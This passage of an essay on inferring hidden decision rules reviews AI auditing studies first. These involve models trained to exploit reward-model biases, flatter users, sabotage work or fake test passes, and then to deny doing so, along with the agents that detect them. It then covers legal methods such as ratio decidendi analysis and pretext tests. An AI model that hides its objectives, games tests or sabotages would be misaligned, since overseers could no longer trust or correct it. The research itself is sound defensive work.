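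Giving the oracle a list of possible words also made it more accurate. Most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password", or no answer, rather than other words from the list. Without activations, an oracle could have been right at most one time in 20, so even the free-text answers drew on information in the activations. An investigator who already suspected income, debt or postcode could use such a list to ask which one a bank's model had relied on. But the oracle would have to choose one of the listed factors even if the model had relied on something else.

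## Testing methods on models with a deliberately planted rule

An investigator who concludes that a bank's model bases its decisions on postcode usually has no known answer to check this against. When researchers plant a rule in a model, they know the answer and can count how often other investigators find it, much as psychologists do with simulated people. Simulated people only make choices, but investigators can also question a language model, read its activations and retrain it.

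### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind. It concerns *reward models*, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training and are meant to imitate human judgment. The researchers invented 52 mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that reward models make them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these mistakes. The model also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. Nothing else connects the 52 behaviours, so this is good evidence that the model had learned one general rule, to do whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it never to admit following this rule.

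Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three of them received a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed.

The successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model for it. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and looking through the features that the sentence activated. But Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well, without access to the model's internals.

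The features were more useful when the investigator started from an omelette recipe containing chocolate. A text search for that recipe found only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote it were for reward models' mistakes. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Four teams are too few to show how much the training data mattered. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. Anthropic also warns that a real model's faults may not trace back to a small set of documents.

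### Naming the motive without the training data

Researchers have since automated the auditor, which lets them repeat the game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that one such agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that exploited reward models' mistakes, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game.

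Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor named the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs when it could read activations through a natural language autoencoder. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in under 3% of runs, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found autoencoder descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

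Prior knowledge helped the researchers choose a layer on which to train the autoencoder, since earlier work had found a feature for reward models' mistakes there. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular odd behaviours but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. The researchers also changed an earlier grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They checked the new scheme against reports they had graded by hand, but the change still favours auditors who can see such evidence.

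The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. These behaviours are easier to find than the motive behind them because they appear in the model's answers, so an auditor can ask for a recipe and notice the chocolate. The motive does not appear in any single answer, and each answer fits many other explanations, such as a liking for sweet food. To name the motive, the auditor has to work out what connects chocolate with, for example, a reluctance to recommend seeing a doctor.

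The auditors' success also depended on where they searched. Those who could search all the training data did worse than those who could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents. The auditors with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected bad behaviour to come from there.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treat everyone else normally. Some of these behaviours are general habits, but the last is closer to a decision rule because the auditor has to find the fact that triggers it.

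The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained every model to deny the behaviour, using either a milder method that gave the model denials to imitate or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, the models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and the models trained on documents to about 51%. In the first release of the models, the stronger method reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

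The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator completed 16 runs on each model with each configuration.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
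| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening is supplied, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a standard set of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. The helper is a second language model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all and returns the results.

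Success depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and received milder denial training, but 22.2% for those that had learned from demonstrations and received stronger denial training. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but averaged only about 31% on the two groups trained on demonstrations. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

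Tools that read or alter activations helped mainly with the easiest group, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger denial training, they lowered average success by three or four percentage points.

### Why tools using only inputs and outputs did best

One reason is that the models had learned to keep secrets when answering as an assistant, but not necessarily when writing in another role. When the agent had the model that praised Anthropic's researchers write a user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated different users. With this tool and the helper, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Continuing raw text probably worked so well on models trained on documents because it resembled their training.

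Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often used its tools badly. It never had the model continue raw text in two-thirds of the runs where it could. Other tools distracted it. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent also sometimes guessed wrong when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. Its features were related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for that kind of cheating.

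The ranking therefore does not show that activations contain less useful information than answers. Without the helper, the three best tools were no better than conversation. The tools that reported features and activation descriptions used 50 fixed prompts, so the agent could not use them to test a particular suspicion. A better investigator might also use the same evidence more effectively.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules more like a loan officer's. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each rule used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite facts the rule didn't use. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

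When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any tool that examined the model's internals. When they were missing or false, the most useful tools estimated how much a small change in each fact would shift the decision, which raised accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Circuit tracing, sparse features and the *logit lens*, which turns intermediate activations into likely words, did not reliably improve accuracy. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to these tools mostly detecting which facts were in the text and their values, rather than which facts affected the decision.

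### Lightly retraining a few parameters

A method published in November 2026 looks for a hidden behaviour by testing how readily a model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model briefly on open examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random share of the trainable parameters, usually 3–25%. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it openly. They compare the result with what the same model learns when all those parameters can change:

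recovered share = behaviour score with few parameters / behaviour score with all of them

If too few parameters can change, no model learns anything, and if too many can, every model learns the behaviour.

The researchers first planted five behaviours, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the model's instructions said nobody would review its answers. Ten standard ways of drawing out hidden behaviour failed to distinguish these models from controls, but retraining 5% of the parameters succeeded in all five cases. Retraining also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviours. The researchers had chosen those seven models partly because they showed their behaviours clearly.

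Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Earlier work had found that Gemma3-27b-it expresses distress in long conversations, and the method distinguished it from two models that don't. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. That comparison is less convincing, because Qwen's safety training may have made it particularly resistant to the other two behaviours.

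The investigator must already suspect a behaviour to use the method, which does not reveal what triggers that behaviour. An investigator could use it to test whether a bank's model is inclined to reject people from one postcode, but would need other tests to find out when the model does so.

### Whether planted rules resemble natural ones

Planted rules come from much less varied data than rules that arise in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) tested how much this matters by planting three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, in small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often.

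How easily investigators could identify a behaviour still varied widely. It was often hardest when the researchers had built the behaviour into an ordinary stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. Behaviours were also usually harder to identify when they had been copied into a fresh model by training it on a planted model's answers. With activation oracles, investigators identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the copies. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the specially written training text leaves a recognisable style, which the copies do not inherit. Success on planted rules may therefore overstate how well some methods would work on natural ones.

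But planting a rule can make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the *Pando* models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. They retrained 80 of the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. If some methods did poorly because the original training had damaged the models, that weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that methods that do poorly on simple planted rules are unlikely to do well in real audits.

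Training can also plant a behavior by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the examples in their stronger denial training ended with a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The models learned to invent replies from the user. An auditor who correctly reported this would have been marked wrong because the behavior wasn't in the answer key. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

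The tests on Gemma and Qwen are more direct evidence that a method can work when no rule has been planted. So is the case in which autoencoders helped trace Claude's replies in Russian to faulty training data. But these are only three cases, and all concern visible behaviours. They do not show that the methods could identify an unknown motive that connects many behaviours, which the auditing game requires.

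### False alarms

Tests on models with planted rules need to measure false alarms as well as successes, because an auditor who accused every model would catch every one with a planted rule. AuditBench's scoring does not penalise wrong guesses, so an agent that submits nine wrong guesses and one right one succeeds. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method gives false alarms.

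In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work without trying to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions for a blind test. A human auditor, working from an automated agent's test conversations, identified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

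The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but they were hard to pick out among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The two harmless models also misbehaved more than the public Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor who flagged every model that scored worse than the public one would have caught all three saboteurs but wrongly accused both harmless models.

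Two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An auditor who accused half of all harmless models would still have a 25% chance of clearing both. Both models had also received extra training, so the test doesn't show how often the auditor would accuse an unaltered model.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters if hidden rules are rare. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden rule, and an audit catches 58% of those models, as the best AuditBench tool did, but also flags 5% of the rest. Only about one in ten flagged models would have a hidden rule.

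## Inferring the rule behind real decisions in courts and workplaces

There is no record of the true rule behind a judge's or employer's decision to check an answer against, so an investigator usually has to infer the rule from what they did and wrote. Lawyers have long done this. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts must follow the earlier decisions of higher courts, so lawyers have to work out which rule an earlier case stands for. They call this rule the *ratio decidendi*, Latin for "reason for deciding".

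A judge's opinion often does not settle which rule produced the decision. Abramowicz and Stearns (2005), in *Defining Dicta*, observe that judges sometimes identify their holding precisely, but more often describe it loosely or not at all. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* adds that a stated rule may be too wide or too narrow, and that judges hearing the same appeal may state unrelated rules. Even when a court states its ratio, later courts do not have to follow the exact wording, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*.

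### Goodhart's method

In 1930, the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed a method for finding the rule behind a decision without relying on the rule the judge stated. Lücke (1989) explains in *Ratio Decidendi* that a lawyer first finds the facts the judge treated as material, then the decision the judge based on them. In *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925), a mother died of shock after seeing a car accident that endangered her child, and her husband won damages. The case also covers bystanders who die of shock if the judge treated her being the child's mother as immaterial, but not if the judge treated it as material.

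Goodhart's method sets aside the judge's statement of the rule but relies on what the judge wrote or implied about which facts mattered. It will miss any fact that influenced the judge but does not appear in the opinion.

J. L. Montrose objected in 1957 that "facts" could mean either the particular facts of the case or the classes they belong to. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, and the House of Lords ruled that a manufacturer could be liable to her. The snail could be classed as something that makes drinks harmful or as something that makes any product harmful, and the two descriptions give rules that cover different cases.

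Julius Stone showed how quickly the possible rules behind a decision multiply. Samek quotes his example of a report containing nine facts in *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process and the Ratio Decidendi*. A rule could require any combination of these facts, which gives 511 rules that use at least one. If each fact can also be described at three levels of generality, there are more than 262,000 possible rules.

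A. W. B. Simpson argued that the ratio is the rule the judge acted on, even if a narrower rule would have led to the same result. On his account, the judge must have a rule in mind, though not necessarily in precise words, decide that it applies, and deliberately follow it. This is close to express application. The material facts and the result therefore cannot identify the ratio on their own, because a wide rule and a narrow one can fit both.

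Lawyers and psychologists are partly looking for different things. Stone distinguished the reasoning by which a judge reached a decision from the reasoning that later courts must follow, and only the first could be the operative rule. An 1867 case, *Barwick v English Joint Stock Bank*, shows how the two can differ. The judge held an employer liable for an employee's fraud and stated a rule that covered wrongs committed in the course of employment "and for his master's benefit". In 1912 the House of Lords decided a case in which an employee had cheated a client for his own gain. This tested whether liability required a benefit to the employer, and the Lords held the employer liable without one. Their decision settled the law, but it could not show how the 1867 judge would have decided the same facts.

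Sometimes a court gives no reasons. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer had agreed to take cotton arriving on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were sailing from Bombay, and the buyer said he had not meant the one carrying the seller's cotton. The whole judgment was one sentence, in the buyer's favour. Lücke points out that if a ratio had to be a rule stated by the judge, this case would have none, yet lawyers have debated its meaning for generations. One candidate rule is that there is no contract whenever the two sides mean different things. Another is that there is no contract only if neither side had reason to know what the other meant. The result in *Raffles* fits both rules, which would give different results if the seller had known which ship the buyer had in mind.

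### Coding large numbers of opinions

Researchers can also look for patterns across many cases using *content analysis*, in which they select a set of opinions, record the same features of each one, and analyse the results, usually with statistics. *Coding Case Law for Public Health Law Evaluation* (Hall, 2023) describes a 1977 study that recorded the presence or absence of 167 factors in 79 zoning cases. With more factors than cases, an equation that gives each factor its own weight could probably reproduce every outcome even if the factors were irrelevant, so researchers have to narrow the list before fitting the equation.

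Some features of an opinion are explicit, such as whether the court cites a particular doctrine, while others require the coder's judgment. To study doctrines that courts apply without naming them, researchers could use separate codes for opinions that name a doctrine and rely on it, opinions that go through its test without naming it, and opinions that mention it only in passing. The second code would not establish that the judge applied the doctrine unconsciously, since the judge may have had it in mind and seen no need to cite it.

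Two coders often disagree about features like this, so researchers have both of them read a sample of the opinions independently. The simple percentage of agreement can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 opinions and each finds seven that apply a doctrine without naming it, but they agree on only four of these. They also agree that 90 opinions do not apply it, so their total agreement is 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

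kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87, which gives a kappa of only 0.54. Hall cites a rule of thumb that a kappa of 0.8 is good and that values from 0.67 to 0.8 support tentative conclusions, though some methodologists think this is too strict for rare features. He recommends reporting the figure for each feature, since a high average can hide poor agreement on the one that matters. In a 1987 study he cites, law students coded the clarity and completeness of opinions "with some degree of reliability", which suggests that coding by judgment is possible but imperfect.

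Perfect agreement among coders would show only that they read the opinions the same way. Judges choose facts and reasons that support the result, so their opinions can be incomplete or distorted without containing any lies. Hall gives the example of race, which courts usually mention only when they think it may be legally relevant. A researcher measuring the effect of race from opinions would therefore lack data on race in most of the cases where the court thought it irrelevant. Comparing an appeal court's account with the trial court's, or with a dissenting judge's, can reveal some omissions, but not facts that nobody wrote down.

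### Bail and traffic courts

Other researchers skip the stated reasons and fit rules to the decisions, as psychologists do in strategy classification. Mandeep Dhami did this in 2003 with bail decisions in two London courts, in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*. She compared a model that weighed all the relevant information with the *matching heuristic*, a relative of take-the-best that applies to one case at a time. It works as follows:

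1. For each fact, find the value that most often goes with a decision against the defendant.
2. Rank the facts by how often that value leads to such a decision.
3. Check the facts in order. At the first one with the unfavourable value, predict a decision against the defendant and stop.
4. If none of the first *k* facts has that value, predict a decision in the defendant's favour.

The researcher chooses the *k* that predicts best on part of the data and then tests the rule on the rest.

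The simple rule predicted better in both courts. It relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, and Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing the buck". These earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case, which makes it less likely that the judges were weighing those characteristics indirectly by following the prosecution. But an unrecorded fact could have influenced both the prosecution and the judge.

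Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer objected to Dhami's comparison of the matching heuristic with weighing because the heuristic had an extra adjustable value, *k*. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) tried to make the comparison fairer. They coded 639 files from two traffic judges in an Israeli town, let the number of facts used vary in both kinds of model, and tested the models on cases not used for fitting. They did not reproduce Dhami's result, but the matching heuristic did nearly as well as weighing while using only a fraction of the facts.

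They also found that the simple rule involves choices that are easy to overlook. Suppose 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women receive severe sentences. A researcher who compares counts would treat being male as the unfavourable value, because more men than women received severe sentences. One who compares rates would treat being female as unfavourable, because 90% is more than 75%. The two versions of the rule can make opposite predictions from the same record.

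The Israeli study does not directly test Dhami's explanation. Leiser and Schatzberg used facts such as the seriousness of the offence, previous offences and whether the driver came to court, but no recommendation from the police or prosecution, so their models could not have detected judges who were following one. They also had to guess how the judges traded off fines, licence suspensions and prison, and gave the three equal weight. Both judges declined to discuss how they reached their decisions, so there were no self-reports to compare with the models.

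Leiser and Schatzberg stress that a good fit alone does not validate a model as an account of the decision process. As with take-the-best and weighted adding, the two models can agree on every decision if one fact, such as the prosecution's view, has overwhelming weight. Court files rarely contain the search records or response times that might distinguish the models.

### Recovering legal rules with classification trees

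A *classification tree* is a series of questions about a case, each of which depends on the answers before it. A program finds the question that best separates the two outcomes, then looks for the best next question within each group, and then removes branches that add little. *The Statistical Analysis of Judicial Decisions and Legal Rules with Classification Trees* (2010), by the political scientist Kastellec, argues that trees suit legal rules because many legal rules also proceed by steps. For example, if a private person carried out a search, a court may never need to ask whether the search was reasonable.

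To test the method, he simulated 300 libel cases from a known rule. The defendant was liable only if the statement scored at least 4 out of 10 for falsity and at least 6 for malice, with random errors in both measurements. He then fitted a decision tree and a logistic regression, which adds up points for each factor, to the cases.

The regression classified 82% of the cases correctly. The tree classified 86% correctly, or 83% in *cross-validation*, which tests the tree on cases left out while building it. The two predicted about equally well, but under the regression, enough malice could make up for a lack of falsity, which the true rule did not allow. The tree required both for liability, though with cutoffs of 4.8 for falsity and 5 for malice. The test favoured trees because the planted rule was itself a short series of yes-or-no questions. The regression would have been better suited to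 a rule that added up points.

Kastellec then turned to real cases in which the US Supreme Court decided whether a police search was reasonable and federal appeals courts decided whether prosecutors could use a confession.

| Cases | Number | Always predicting the commoner outcome | Tree, same cases | Tree, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, 1962–1972 | 65 | 55% | 72% | 65% |
| Searches, 1962–1976 | 89 | 54% | 71% | 65% |
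| Searches, 1962–1984 | 169 | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| Confessions, 1946–1966 | 232 | 74% | 88% | 85% |
| Confessions, 1967–1971 | 198 | 77% | 88% | 88% |
| Confessions, 1972–1981 | 238 | 82% | 92% | 92% |

The earliest decision tree for search cases predicted that the Court would accept partial searches and reject full searches of a home, a business or a person. By 1984, the tree predicted that the Court would reject a home search only if the police had no warrant and no exception applied, which fits the Court's turn to the right in those years. But in cross-validation, that last tree was right in only 64% of cases, four percentage points better than predicting that every search was reasonable, so it is weak evidence that the Court followed any particular rule.

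The confession trees did much better, perhaps because the courts hear different kinds of cases. The Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to take hard ones, while the appeals courts have to hear every appeal, including many routine ones. Even if a rule cleanly decides most disputes, it may be hard to infer from the decisions of a court that mainly hears the disputes it doesn't clearly settle.

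These trees also show a rule changing. The tree for the years up to 1966 does not include whether the police had warned the suspect. That year, the Supreme Court required such warnings in *Miranda v. Arizona*. In the next five years, the courts excluded 23 of 28 confessions where the police had given no warning and there were no mitigating circumstances, which is good evidence that the new rule affected decisions. The courts allowed 101 of 104 confessions where there were mitigating circumstances, such as the suspect having volunteered the confession. If coders take such facts from the opinions, some of this second pattern may arise because judges who allow a confession have a reason to mention that the suspect volunteered it.

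Trees can also predict well from facts that no judge would give as a reason. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking* compares how well trees and legal experts forecast the Court's decisions in its 2002 term before the Court announced them. The trees used general features of each case, such as which lower court it came from, and got 75% of the outcomes right, against 59% for the experts. This could work even if the justices don't care where a case came from, because the lower court's identity could stand in for the kind of ruling it tends to make.

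### Testing an employer's reason

Prediction over hundreds of cases is little help to one person who thinks an employer has lied about why it rejected them. US courts approach that problem through the steps set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, had lost his job in a round of layoffs and joined a protest that blocked roads to the company's plant. When he applied for a job there again, the company turned him down and cited the protest. The Court set out three steps for a claim like his:

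1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection. It does not have to prove that this was the real reason.
3. The applicant tries to show that the stated reason is a *pretext*, a cover for discrimination.

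The first step rules out two common innocent explanations, that the applicant was unqualified or that there was no vacancy. The second requires the employer to give a reason specific enough to test. For the third, the Court suggested checking whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had taken part in comparable acts. Such employees help distinguish the two possible rules, because a rule against disruptive protesters would exclude them but a rule against Black applicants would not.

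An employee who proves that the employer's stated reason is false can still lose the case. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved the reasons a Missouri correctional centre gave for dismissing Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, but found that Hicks had not shown that the campaign against him was racial rather than personal. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that disbelieving the employer permits a finding of discrimination but does not require one.

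Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an employer dismissed someone for the stated reason, a 25% chance that the cause was race, and a 25% chance that it was a personal grudge. Disproving the stated reason leaves race and the grudge at 50% each, which is not enough for the employee, who has to show that discrimination is more likely than not. But the fact that the employer gave a false reason is also evidence. If employers always hide a racial motive and hide a grudge only half the time, the probability of race rises to two-thirds.

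In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may find discrimination without further proof if the employee has made the initial showing and offered enough evidence that the employer's reason is false. There are exceptions, for instance if the record conclusively reveals some other, lawful reason. A manufacturer had dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, and said that he kept poor records of attendance. Reeves offered evidence that the records were accurate, and a jury found that he was dismissed because of his age. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

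The word "pretext" suggests a lie, and several appeals courts ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason. A supervisor who applied a racial rule without realizing it and then confabulated another reason might pass that test. Evidence about how the supervisor treated comparable employees could still reveal the rule, because it does not depend on the supervisor's sincerity.

The Supreme Court returned to the first step in June 2025, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. A heterosexual woman said her employer had denied her a promotion and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The lower court had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The justices unanimously rejected that requirement but left the three steps in place. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, criticised the steps themselves, as he had in another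 case that March. He objected, among other things, that the third step requires proof that the stated reason was a pretext, even though an employee may win under the statute by showing that race or sex was one motive among several.

### Comparing jurors in *Flowers v. Mississippi*

Courts use a similar test in jury selection. Each side in a US trial may strike some prospective jurors without giving a reason, but may not strike anyone because of race. Under *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), if the circumstances suggest that a prosecutor struck a juror because of race, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it was the real one. In *comparative juror analysis*, the judge checks whether the stated reason applies equally to jurors of another race whom the prosecutor did not strike.

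Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for murdering four people at a furniture store in 1996, with the same lead prosecutor each time. In the sixth trial, the state struck five of the six Black prospective jurors it could have struck. One was Carolyn Wright. The state said that she knew several defence witnesses, that she had worked at the same Walmart as Flowers's father, and that the furniture store had once sued her over a debt. The Supreme Court compared her with white prospective jurors, including Pamela Chesteen:

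| | Carolyn Wright | Pamela Chesteen |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Black | White |
| People involved in the case whom she knew | 34 | 31 |
| Contact with Flowers's family | Worked at the same store as his father | Served several of them as a bank teller |
| Sued by the furniture store | Yes | No |
| State's decision | Struck | Not struck |

A rule against jurors with many connections to the case should have excluded both women, unless the cutoff fell between 31 and 34 connections, which nobody proposed. A rule against Black jurors and a rule against anyone the store had sued both fit the two decisions. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the first two stated reasons, but not against the third, the lawsuit. Justice Thomas relied on the lawsuit in his dissent. The majority answered that the debt was 13 years old and paid off, and that the state had not explained why it would affect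 her judgment. However, the majority had no white juror with a similar debt to compare her with.

Other evidence was needed. If the state had really worried about connections, it should have asked white jurors about theirs, yet it asked Chesteen no individual follow-up questions on the subject. It asked the five struck Black jurors 145 questions in total, or 29 each, and the 11 white jurors who served only 12, or about one each. In the first four trials, it had tried to strike all 36 Black prospective jurors it had the chance to strike. In 2019 the Court ruled 7–2 for Flowers, holding that these facts taken together showed that discrimination had substantially motivated the strike against Wright, without saying that any one of them would have been enough.

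### What field records add and leave out

A laboratory study could not have produced that history. Volunteers sorting lines or choosing imaginary homes have little reason to hide their rule, but a prosecutor who admits to striking jurors because of their race may lose the conviction. Field records show how people decide when they face such consequences, have heavy caseloads and have had years to form habits. These records can also span a change in the law, as the confession cases did with *Miranda*.

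The gaps in these records are rarely random. Nobody has a record of the race of the prospective jurors in Flowers's fifth trial, so the count of strikes excludes that trial. Hall lists the points at which cases drop out before a researcher sees them: many disputes never become legal claims, many claims settle, the losing side often does not appeal, and courts do not publish every opinion. If employers settle the claims with the strongest evidence of discrimination, the remaining cases will mostly be weak, and employers' wins in court will make discrimination look rarer than it is.

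An investigator can sometimes avoid this problem by asking a narrower question. Published opinions are the right record for studying the law that courts announce, but a poor one for estimating how often employers discriminate. Similarly, a bank's files might show that a loan officer treats applicants from one postcode differently, but they omit people there who never applied because the bank had already turned down their neighbours.
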